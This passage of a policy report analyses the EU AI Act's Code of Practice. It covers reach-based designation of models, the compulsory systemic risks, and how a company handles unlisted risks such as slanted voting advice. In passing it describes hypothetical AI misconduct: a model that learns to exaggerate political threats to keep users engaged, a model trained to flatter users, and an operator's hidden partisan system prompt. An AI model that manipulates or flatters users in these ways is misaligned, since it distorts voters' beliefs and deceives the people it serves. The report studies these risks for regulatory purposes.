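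Röttger and colleagues accept that risks from a model's reach are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they consider these risks far more certain. The likelihood of an AI-assisted biological attack is disputed, whereas the risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". The Act defines risk by probability as well as severity, so a modest but nearly certain harm can deserve as much attention as a severe but unlikely one.

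The paper infers its claim of near-certainty from the premises that models have biases and that very many people use them. It offers no measurement of a change in any population. Widely used models plausibly influence some people, but it is much harder to establish that the influence is large enough to harm a society, because users may notice a slant and discount it, or hear the opposite from friends and newspapers. The strongest point in favour of the claim is that a consistent slant is less likely to cancel out than random errors are.

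The study also has a narrow scope. It leaves out harms from the spread of AI in general, such as disruption of labour markets, because the Act regulates specific models. It leaves out models in critical settings such as hospitals or financial systems, where the danger comes from where the model is used rather than how many people use it. It also excludes indirect exposure, such as reading an article without knowing that a model wrote it. Including such exposure would put practically every internet user within reach of every major model, so the measure would no longer distinguish one model from another. Excluding it is sensible for a threshold, but the count can then understate a model's influence on public debate, much of which may reach people who never open the assistant.

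### How the count would work

The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. The reports would come from the host, meaning whoever makes the model available to those people. A host may be the model's developer, a cloud company that resells access, or a small firm running an open model.

Each host would first count everyone in the EU who sent more than N requests to any of its general-purpose models during the month. The authors want N above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Only hosts whose count exceeded a threshold would have to report. The authors expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of hosts to report. A host above it would keep reporting until it could show that its numbers had fallen.

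For each model, a reporting host would then give three figures:

- registered users who sent more than N requests through an interface such as a chatbot;
- internet addresses that did so without registering;
- customers who sent more than N requests through an API, the channel by which other software calls the model.

Each month, the authority would add up each model's figures from all hosts and compare the total with a second threshold, probably in the millions. Nobody yet knows how many hosts or users there are, so the proposal is to collect reports for several months before fixing either threshold.

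The API figure is incomplete without the other two because one API customer may be a product with many users. Suppose a company has 3 million registered chatbot users, 400,000 unregistered addresses above N, and 20,000 API customers. One of those customers runs a homework app with 600,000 users of its own. Counting only API customers would treat the app as a single user. If the app's maker also reports its users, the total is 4,020,000.

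This total counts some people twice. It includes the app's maker as an API customer as well as the app's users, and it counts anyone who uses both the chatbot and the app once for each. Röttger and colleagues think the overall effect is negligible. That is reasonable for a model far above or below the threshold, but not for one close to it. If the threshold were 4 million, 30,000 people who used both products would be enough to put the example's total on the wrong side of it.

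The paper argues that the authority could not use public information in place of this reporting. Downloads, search volumes and news coverage show interest in a model, but not how many Europeans used it last month or when they stopped. Some of these figures don't exist for closed models, and others are easy to manipulate.

The study also rejects surveys, partly because people rarely know which version of a model they are using. That objection is weaker now, because the study treats a dated release of GPT-4o as a separate model, while the Commission's guidelines usually count all later versions from the same main training run as one model. A survey that identified only the model family would therefore be more useful than the study suggests. The study also objects that the authority would need large, representative samples in every member state, perhaps every month, and this objection still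 holds.

When the concern is political slant, a more serious weakness is that the count ignores what people use a model for. Five million programmers who never ask about politics add as much to the total as five million undecided voters. The total can show where a large effect is possible, but finding out whether there is one requires a different kind of measurement.

It is also unclear who could demand the figures. The paper deliberately leaves open whether the Act permits compulsory reporting, and many hosts are not providers as the Act defines them. The documents that the European Commission tells providers to submit do not include regular user counts.

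### Three objections

Röttger and colleagues record three reasons for caution and decline to weigh them against the benefits.

One objection to a reach criterion is that it would dilute the Act's focus on the most dangerous capabilities and burden more companies. It should add few companies, since the authors expect a few models to have most of the users and the Commission would have to designate each model individually. The burden on those few is a better objection. In the third draft of the Code, the authors found most obligations general enough to cover bias, but considered adversarial testing and protection of the model against theft mainly relevant to frontier capabilities. A provider designated purely for reach would owe those duties too. Under the guidelines, however, measures should be proportionate to the risk, which would probably allow much lighter security for a popular but weak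 model.

The objection that bias is politically contentious is harder to answer. Some governments regard bias as a social or political matter, not a technical safety one, and may see regulating it as an attempt to control speech. The same user threshold would apply whichever way a model leaned, so the count itself is neutral. But someone must then judge whether the model's answers are slanted, which is not a neutral task, and the Commission would supervise that judgement.

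The authors also worry that the authority would need expertise in social effects as well as in weapons and cyberattacks, and might have too few people for both. The Commission already needs much of the expertise in social effects to supervise how ChatGPT's operator assesses risks to elections under the Digital Services Act. Sharing staff between the two laws would help, although a specialist in search engines and social networks may know little about testing a model. Because the Commission can choose whether to designate a model for its reach, it could also start with one model and learn from it before designating more.

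## How much of the danger to democracy do the Code's four compulsory risks cover?

The Code's four compulsory risks cover deliberate, large-scale attempts to influence voters with a systemic-risk model. They probably don't cover a political slant that nobody intended, and they don't cover a gradual narrowing of public debate. Only one of the four, harmful manipulation, deals directly with political influence, and its wording suggests that somebody, or the model itself, is pursuing an aim.

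The four are in Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, under the name "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to bring about attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
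- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory must assess all four compulsory risks for every systemic-risk model, whatever other risks it identifies. One of the four, cyber offence, can threaten an election, for example if a model helps attackers delete voter registers the night before polling. But only harmful manipulation could cover the way ordinary conversations with an assistant change what people believe.

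### How political risks left the main list

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, had a broader list. The law firm Latham & Watkins counts six types of risk: cyber offences, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, says the heading on persuasion and manipulation included election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

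Loss of trust and homogenisation are aggregate effects that can arise without anyone planning them. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq mentions misinformation as well as disinformation, and misinformation usually includes falsehoods that people spread without meaning to deceive. The first draft therefore came much closer than the final Code to covering the slanted assistant.

The drafters then consulted widely. A survey on the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), let participants propose risks for the main list in up to 500 characters. The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

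The third draft, of March 2025, cut the main list to four risks. It moved risks to democratic processes and to non-discrimination to a separate list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The draft's safety section required a signatory to examine one of these only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters also deleted a measure under which signatories would have documented how many business users and end-users they had. They explained that the Act didn't require it and that companies with proprietary models probably kept such figures anyway.

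The final Code of July 2025 keeps the same four compulsory risks but strengthens its treatment of the others. Signatories "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes democratic processes, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and concentration of power when they compile the risks their model could pose. The drafters also added to the characteristics that help show whether a risk is systemic, which now include whether the risk grows with the model's reach.

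| Subject | First draft (November 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the main list | Six types | Four types | The same four |
| Elections and democratic processes | Within persuasion and manipulation | For "potential consideration" | A possible effect of harmful manipulation, and an example for the signatory's own search |
| Discrimination | A type of its own | For "potential consideration", apart from exploitation through manipulation | An example for the signatory's own search, apart from exploitation through manipulation |
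| Loss of trust in the media, more uniform knowledge | Within persuasion and manipulation | Not named | Not named |

The final text restored a duty to consider risks to democratic processes, but it doesn't require signatories to assess them fully in every case. These risks are still not among the four compulsory ones, and a signatory can conclude from its own search for risks that they aren't systemic.

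### Why the drafters narrowed it, and why critics objected

The drafters explained in the third draft that they had removed risks to concentrate on those specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but "better addressed" by the Act's rules on AI systems or by other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms.

The chairs and vice-chairs defended the first reason again when the final Code came out. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They had drafted the chapter assuming that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce those duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

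The most detailed legal criticism comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The group objects that the drafters applied the capability test twice. A model must first be advanced enough to count as a systemic-risk model, and then each of its risks must also come from its advanced capabilities. The group argues that once a model has passed the first test, its provider should consider all its large-scale effects, because under the Act systemic risks grow with reach as well as capability.

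The drafters have a good reason to reject the demand that they drop the second test, because it comes from Article 3(65) of the Act and a code of practice can't remove a condition from the law. But this doesn't explain why manipulation passes the test and discrimination doesn't. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern is general, discrimination also increases with capability. One line of research can't establish this for every kind of bias, but it suggests that the drafters settled an open factual question by leaving discrimination off the list.

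The second reason, that other laws deal with these risks better, was weak in March 2025 and is now somewhat stronger. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from the largest platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology companies, requires no assessment of fundamental rights. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act has since narrowed the gap, but only for that service.

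Civil society groups raised a further objection in *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission whose signatories included the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. They argued that the Act makes providers responsible for all systemic risks, even where somebody else has a duty to deal with the same risk. This is the better reading of Article 55, which contains no general exception for risks that other laws cover. (The presumption for models inside very large platforms is much narrower.)

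The letter also disputes the argument that companies could easily comply with the shorter list because their own safety frameworks already covered the same subjects. According to the letter, only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. If so, a list built on those frameworks would have the same gaps. The drafters could answer that companies at least know how to test for weapons or cyberattacks, while a duty nobody knows how to carry out may produce only paperwork. That could justify lighter methods for political risks, but it is a poor reason to leave them out.

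According to the same letter, representatives of the institutions that negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to reject the narrow interpretation. They included the Spanish Council presidency and the European Parliament's lead negotiators. Their letter is evidence of what some negotiators intended, but a statement made after the Act was adopted has little weight in EU courts, which interpret the text that the legislators adopted.

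Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, objected to the list for different reasons. In its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), it observed that three of the six types mainly assumed malicious users. It argued that the draft almost entirely missed the likely main source of systemic harm, which was "unintentional" harm from immature or unsuitable products used on an enormous scale. One of its examples was the combined effect of biases from many different uses of one model.

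However, Hugging Face also argued that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce them usefully in the model itself. Its approach would have shortened the list in the same area where many civil society groups wanted to add to it. The company had an interest in this, since it speaks for smaller developers who would find such tests expensive. The drafters' best reply is in the final Code's recitals, under which a signatory should take into account the products that others will foreseeably build with its model. A provider can then test for manipulation in a realistic chatbot, though it can't test every product. When the third draft came out, Hugging Face repeated its concerns about the main list but welcomed the plan to update the Code regularly.

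Criticism continued after the Code was finished. Hacker and colleagues describe a "fundamental rights gap" in the final Code, because it lists fundamental rights among the types and sources of risk but not as a specified risk. They accept that a signatory's own search for risks could bring discrimination and false information back in, but they doubt that providers and the AI Office will rely on it in practice. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) found even the reference to democratic processes too abstract and wanted the Code to name concrete threats, such as vote suppression. It was wrong to say that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, since Appendix 1.1 also names democratic processes as an example for the signatory's search.

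The gap matters for political slant mainly because the final Code obliges signatories to consider democratic processes but leaves them to decide whether to take the risk any further. A company that would rather not measure its model's slant can readily argue for stopping there, because it is so uncertain whether slant is specific to high-impact capabilities.

### What counts as harmful manipulation

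The Code's entry on harmful manipulation begins with the word "enabling". The Code also uses that word for weapons and cyberattacks, where the model typically gives somebody the means to do harm, but not for loss of control, where the model may cause the harm itself. The entry on weapons also covers "attacks or accidents", so the drafters mentioned unintended harm when they had it in mind, and the entry on manipulation has no equivalent of "accidents".

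For this risk to apply, the model must enable the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". In ordinary English, a strategy requires an aim and a plan for achieving it, so the word "strategic" is the main obstacle to including a bias that nobody intended. The third draft instead said "targeted distortion" and included a guide for applying the term. Under the guide, the risk existed unless a provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that its model would let a product use certain manipulative techniques, "irrespective of the intention" of the company behind the product.

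The final Code contains neither the guide nor the phrase about intention, so a company could argue that intention now matters. But the drafters may just have wanted a shorter text, since the guide depended on separate Commission guidelines about prohibited AI practices. The guide also wouldn't have helped much with mild slant, because it concerned techniques that were subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". An assistant uses none of these when it happens to mention the cost of one party's tax plan first.

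The strategy may not have to come from a human. Appendix 1.3 lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive among the possible sources of systemic risk. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping people in conversation, and the model learns to exaggerate political threats because frightened users stay longer. Nobody at the company planned the distortion, but a reasonable reader could call it strategic because it serves an aim.

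"Distortion" means more than influence, since a good argument can change someone's mind without distorting anything. But the Code lists persuasion as a separate means, alongside deception and "personalised targeting", so selective but true statements can be enough if they leave people with a distorted picture. The final text is wider than the third draft because a change in beliefs is now sufficient. The third draft required that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that this cause or be likely to cause significant harm on a large scale.

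The distortion must also work "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Targeting people usually means choosing them. But personalised targeting is listed separately among the means, so targeting a population need not involve a different message for each voter. Someone who deliberately gives every user of a popular assistant the same slant can be targeting a large population. If the slant is accidental, it reaches those users without anyone having chosen them.

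The rest of the definition supports a broad reading more. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect", a phrase that describes a subtle slant well. It also states that manipulative capabilities "could undermine democratic processes", so a signatory need not show that a model has changed an election before assessing the risk. But that sentence describes a possible effect of manipulation, and doesn't bring every threat to democracy within the definition.

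Where the appendix is unclear, signatories agree to interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The recitals also call for an interpretation that serves the Code's purpose. Both favor the broad reading, since a large accidental effect may be worse than a small deliberate one. But including every widespread effect on beliefs would make the word "strategic" meaningless.

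### Five cases

A paid influence campaign clearly counts, because it has a strategy and a chosen population. For example, a political consultancy might use a model to hold thousands of simultaneous conversations with undecided voters, adapting its arguments to each person's worries. This would count even if most of the model's statements were true.

An operator's hidden slant also falls within the definition if enough people use the product. For instance, the operator could use the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to tell its chatbot to present one party favourably without mentioning the instruction. The definition should also apply when the provider is the operator, because the Code defines use of a model to include use by the signatory. The provider would then have to assess its own conduct, which is awkward, but its dual role is no reason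 to exempt the most direct form of influence.

A bias that nobody intended probably falls outside the four compulsory risks, because it isn't strategic. The Code does list discriminatory bias and a tendency to produce misinformation among the sources of systemic risk, but a source of risk isn't itself a specified risk. Those who would include unintended bias can also point out that users can't easily detect it and that it may affect millions of people. The answer could change once the provider knows about the bias. A company that keeps it because correcting it would offend a government or an important customer has an aim, and its conduct begins to resemble the operator's hidden slant. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, raised the related problem of models that can manipulate people even though nobody designed them to.

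As a threat to democracy, flattery fits the definition of harmful manipulation poorly. An assistant that agrees too readily with its users may make them more certain of the political views they already hold. If the left-wing half of its users moved three points to the left and the right-wing half moved three points to the right, the average opinion would stay the same while the population became more divided. This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that trained its model to flatter people because flattered people return more often would have a strategy, but its aim would be to sell subscriptions. A determined regulator could still argue that making people depend on an assistant counts as distorted behaviour, which the definition includes.

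A decline in the variety of views in public debate falls outside the four compulsory risks, even on a generous reading. Each answer a model gives may be accurate, balanced and useful to the person who asked for it. Variety is lost only when many people bring the same points to the same argument, even though no one has targeted them or distorted their beliefs. The Code's first draft named the homogenisation of knowledge, but under the final Code a signatory needs to assess it only if its own search identifies it as a systemic risk.

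These distinctions depend largely on what each party wanted, which a company may be unable to see from its own records. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office discusses the Code with its signatories, took a different approach when it considered scenarios of harmful manipulation on 27 March 2026. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, sorted the scenarios by context of exposure, meaning the setting in which people encounter the influence.

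That is a useful way to plan tests, because a hidden instruction and an accidental slant can reach a voter through the same chat window and in the same words. A test of that setting could measure both. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the EU's GPAI taskforce discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. But a taskforce discussion doesn't change the Code, so it can't make accidental slant a compulsory risk.

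### What the persuasion experiments found

Researchers have shown in large randomised trials that conversations with a model can change political opinions. Participants typically state their opinion, talk to a model that argues for a position, and state their opinion again. The researchers compare them with people who had a different conversation or none. Because the researchers assign participants to these groups at random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the conversation caused it.

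In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. Methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' statements less accurate.

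This evidence only partly fits the Code's definition, which emphasises personalised targeting. Giving everyone the same well-argued message may be almost as effective, which makes the slant of a widely used assistant more worrying than the definition suggests.

The study also complicates the drafters' case for restricting the list to frontier risks. Larger models were more persuasive, but the right training could make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The risk of manipulation can therefore still be greater in the most advanced models, but it is not unique to them. If manipulation can be on the list anyway, the drafters needed a better reason to leave out other risks that also exist in weaker models.

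In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real national election. In the United States, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved voters who had favoured the other side by about 10 points.

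The models relied mostly on facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks, although some of their claims were wrong. Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate statements in all three countries. This shows how hard it will be to apply the word "distortion". A voter who changes sides after hearing accurate facts has learned something, but may still have a distorted picture of the choice if those facts all favoured one candidate.

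In a newer study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about finance and health as well as public policy. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops systemic-risk models. They considered existing ways of evaluating manipulation too limited, so they proposed studying people in specific settings. Their work partly answers Hugging Face's objection by showing that a developer can test manipulation in context, but it also supports the objection, because a result about financial advice may reveal little about political advice.

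Poland is the only EU country in these three studies, so they are a thin basis for judging risks "at Union level", especially as the Polish and American effects differed so much.

### From a trial to an electorate

A change of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate affects the result only if it changes how people vote or whether they vote. It doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. For example, someone whose support rises from 10 points to 14 will still vote against that candidate.

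Trials can also overstate what an assistant does in everyday life. Researchers pay participants to have a political conversation, which many users never have with an assistant. The models in the two political studies were also instructed to persuade, unlike most assistants. The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of the original effect remained a month later, which is a lot for one conversation but much less than the immediate effect.

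These differences can reduce an effect a great deal. Suppose that one million of an assistant's ten million users discuss an election with it, and that a model instructed to persuade would change the vote of one in 25 of them. That would be 40,000 votes. If a third of the changes last until polling day, about 13,300 remain. If an accidental slant is only a fifth as effective as deliberate persuasion, it changes about 2,700 votes, far fewer than the 50,000 in this report's opening example. (All the numbers in this calculation are invented, apart from the rough share that lasts.)

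Other differences could make the real effect larger. A trial usually involves one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, but people may consult the same assistant for years and come to trust it. Companies have also replaced the models tested in the 2025 studies with more capable ones. Trial participants rarely know each other, while real users repeat what they learn to friends and colleagues, so an assistant can influence people who have never used it.

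In a real campaign, voters also hear from parties, journalists and rival assistants, which may offset an assistant's slant or add to it. If nearly everyone uses assistants with similar tendencies, there are few unaffected people to compare the users with.

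## What must a company do about a risk to society that is not on the compulsory list?

A signatory must search for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones and report to the AI Office how it searched. It has to measure, limit and monitor an unlisted risk only if it concludes from the search that the risk is systemic. When harm builds up from many ordinary uses, the signatory is free to conclude that the risk is not systemic, and it has a strong incentive to do so because it then avoids a great deal of work.

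Suppose a signatory company runs a popular assistant and is about to switch it to a new systemic-risk model. Users of the current version have complained about its voting advice. When undecided voters describe their priorities and ask whom to vote for, it usually recommends the same two of their country's six parties. Nobody at the company intended this, and the assistant gives sensible reasons for each recommendation. The pattern probably doesn't count as harmful manipulation, so if the company must address it at all, it must do so as an unlisted risk.

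### Compiling the list

Under Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, the company must first list risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". The word "could" makes the threshold for listing a risk low. The company works from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five protected interests in the Act's definition. It must also draw on the appendix's examples, such as public mental health, economic security, concentration of power and democratic processes. Voting advice that favours two parties is an obvious candidate for the list.

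The company must also consider what it already knows about the model and similar models, including anything it has learned by monitoring them after release. This includes users' complaints and any published study of a rival assistant whose model has much the same capabilities. The company must also consider relevant information from the AI Office. For example, if the AI Office warned about voting advice, every signatory would have to consider the warning when it next compiled a list of risks.

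One of the chapter's recitals also supports a long list of risks. In it, signatories recognise that precaution matters most where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment, and that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when identifying systemic risks. If the number of people asking a company's model for voting advice doubles every few months, the company can't ignore the subject just because few people asked last year.

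### Deciding which risks are systemic

The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list and identifies which are systemic. Appendix 1.2.1 treats the three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk as essential characteristics.

An aggregate effect is most likely to fail the first condition, that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The company can argue that a much weaker model could recommend the same two parties. Whether that argument works depends on what "specific to" means, which is disputed.

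Appendix 1.2.2 adds six "contributing characteristics", which inform the decision but aren't conditions. They fit the voting advice unevenly.

| Contributing characteristic | Does it fit the voting advice? |
|---|---|
| The risk increases with capabilities | Perhaps, if voters more often follow a recommendation that is better argued |
| The risk increases with reach | Yes |
| The risk can materialise rapidly | Mostly not, since the effect builds up over a campaign |
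| The risk can set off other risks or chain reactions | Possibly, if the favoured parties gain publicity that future models learn from |
| The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes for an election result, although the company can correct the assistant |
| A few actors or events can cause a disproportionate impact | Not if the actors are the users, but yes if the event is one company's training decision |

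The characteristics of speed and disproportionate impact fit a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic better than a gradual change in how people vote. This is unsurprising because the drafters concentrated on the compulsory risks, which Hacker and colleagues describe as largely traditional AI safety concerns. The Code gives reach the same standing as speed, and it doesn't tell signatories to count characteristics. A company that did so would tend to rank sudden harm by a few people above slow harm from ordinary use.

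The list of risk sources in Appendix 1.3 gives more support for treating aggregate effects as a systemic risk. It includes the number of business users and end-users, counting people who use the model through another company's product. It also includes the ability to persuade, the vulnerability of the social environment and interactions with other AI models. Political bias isn't on the list, but the list is expressly non-exhaustive. These sources help to explain how millions of acceptable answers could together cause harm, but the risk must still be shown to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

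User numbers also affect which version of a model the company must examine. Many companies give the public a cheaper version and reserve the most capable one for paying customers, so a company that tested only its best version could miss the one most voters use. The Code's glossary largely prevents this. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including those "used widely". But this definition doesn't cover a free assistant that runs on a separate, smaller model if the Act doesn't class that model as having systemic risk.

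METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how easily a company could overlook elections while following the Code's general structure. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for companies. A company using the template always selects the four compulsory risks. It selects others based partly on whether they stem from advanced capabilities and partly on characteristics such as speed and asymmetric impact. Reach isn't one of those characteristics, although the template lists the number of users elsewhere as a feature of deployment. Its examples of risks to review include economic security and concentration of power but not democratic processes.

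METR focused the draft template on catastrophic risks and warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code, so its omissions aren't evidence of what the Code requires. But a company that copied the template without checking it against Appendix 1.1 might never consider the voting advice its model gives.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that giving providers extensive discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human oversight. Their concern applies at least as strongly to unlisted risks, because the company compiles the list of those risks, applies the test and pays for any work that follows.

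### If the company identifies the risk

A company that identifies an unlisted risk as systemic has to treat it almost like one on the compulsory list. Under Measure 2.2, the company develops scenarios for the risk, such as a national campaign in which 600,000 users ask its assistant for voting advice. The number of scenarios and their detail need only be "appropriate".

The company then gathers information that isn't tied to a particular model (Measure 3.1). The Code suggests surveys, interviews with lay people and community consultations about how models affect people. These methods would suit the voting advice well, but the Code lists them as examples alongside web searches and literature reviews. A company could therefore do only desk research and never speak to a voter, provided that its search was appropriately broad and deep for the risk.

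Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its setting allows it to do. The word "effects" matters most for an aggregate harm, because testing only the model's answers can reveal the two-party pattern in the voting advice but not whether anyone votes differently. The wording "and/or" allows the company to test only the answers. But the evaluation must suit the risk, which here lies in what voters do with the advice.

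The evaluations must also meet the standards in Appendix 3. Their results must be reproducible and fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test. The testers need relevant expertise, which here means knowledge of elections as well as of AI. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and independent outside evaluators must normally run tests too. These requirements give the company a good reason to prefer the conclusion that its voting advice isn't a systemic risk.

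Some of these standards are better suited to testing for dangerous capabilities than for widespread tendencies. Testers must get the best performance they can out of the model, because one excellent answer about a weapon could be enough to cause harm. For voting advice, the typical answer matters more than the best one. The appendix partly allows for this by requiring tests that match the model's expected use, so testers would have to question the assistant much as real voters do.

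The evidence the AI Office receives has a similar weakness. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose an even-handed assistant would recommend one of the two favoured parties a third of the time, while the company's assistant does so 60% of the time. Five answers are too few to distinguish them reliably, since the even-handed assistant would recommend one of those parties in at least three of five answers about 21% of the time. But the report must also contain all the relevant results, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

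Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require the company to model how the risk could lead to harm and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is sensible where the evidence is poor, but it lets two companies with the same data reach different conclusions without either being clearly wrong.

After release, the company must monitor the identified risk (Measure 3.5). Because it runs the assistant itself, it must monitor the assistant as well as the underlying model. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, talking regularly to affected people, analysing use in ways that protect privacy, and supporting outside research. The company must normally also give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

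These monitoring duties apply to identified systemic risks, so the company has no clear duty to monitor a risk it left off its last list, even though it must use monitoring information when it compiles the next one. Complaints and outside research may then be the only ways for voting advice to get back onto the list. The AI Office seems to want monitoring to help find new risks too, since CADE reports that the Office's discussion at the taskforce's July meeting covered identifying risks after release as well as managing them.

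Even for an identified risk, a company needn't commission outside evaluations or give outside evaluators access if it shows that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published, so the company might never have examined its voting advice. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee a materially different scenario or know of differences that would materially increase the risk. An assistant that had gained millions of users since the reference model's release should fail that test, even if it gave the same answers.

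### How much slant is acceptable?

Before proceeding with the model, the company must decide whether each identified systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. For a compulsory risk, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers defined by capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For an unlisted risk, the company may use "other appropriate" acceptance criteria if tiers aren't suitable, and the Code doesn't expressly require those criteria to be measurable.

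Letting a company use criteria other than capability tiers is useful as well as lenient. There is no obvious level of capability at which voting advice becomes dangerous, so compulsory tiers might lead a company to measure the wrong thing. A better criterion would limit how far the assistant's recommendations may depart from an even-handed pattern.

The company might choose a criterion that ignores the pattern, such as accepting the risk if reviewers find 98% of individual recommendations reasonable. The assistant in the example could easily pass, because each recommendation has sensible reasons. But the company must also justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and this criterion can't ensure that because the harm comes from the pattern across reasonable recommendations.

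The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and it can't proceed until it finds the risk acceptable. If necessary, it must change the model's behaviour, restrict access or withdraw the model. It might want to argue that a rival's assistant is just as slanted. At the July meeting, the AI Office considered clauses based on a related argument, which let a provider change its safety approach because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe models. CADE reports that the AI Office wanted providers to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

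Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that providers decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. This overstates the case for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria in a document that the AI Office receives unredacted, and keep track of key decisions in case it asks for them. The objection is stronger when a company decides that a risk isn't systemic, because it then never has to set acceptance criteria for that risk.

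### Why incident reports would miss it

The duty to report serious incidents is a poor backstop for slow harm, because most of the incidents it covers happen at a specific time. Under Commitment 9, the company must send its first report within two to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the kind of incident.

The incident category closest to the voting advice is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which has the 15-day limit. But the company would have to identify an obligation that the advice breached, and it is hard to find a general EU duty on private assistants to treat political parties evenly. If the assistant came under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, the company's failure to assess risks to elections might qualify, but the incident would then be that failure rather than the effect on voters.

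The required contents of the report also assume a traceable event. The company must give the start and end dates, the chain of events, and the outputs that led to the harm. The two-party pattern has no clear start, and no particular answer changed the election result. The Code accepts approximate dates, indirect causes and harm to a group. The report also covers patterns found in monitoring, including aggregate data on near misses, but those patterns have to be connected to a serious incident and can't substitute for one.

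This also affects the search for risks, because serious incidents are one of its inputs. Serious incidents can also require the company to update its Model Report, but for slow harm the update has to be triggered in other ways. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a material change in the model's use has undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. A sharp rise in requests for voting advice could be such a change. The company must also normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months, except for models that haven't changed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. The Code partly corrects this, if the company notices changes in how people use the assistant.

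### Two reports on the same assistant

When the company writes its Model Report, it could dispose of the voting advice in a short entry:

> We considered risks to democratic processes. We train our model to be even-handed about politics. Weaker models can give similar voting advice, so any remaining slant is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and we have not identified it as a systemic risk. We assess deliberate political influence in our harmful manipulation assessment.

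A thorough entry would start from the complaints and follow the procedure to the end:

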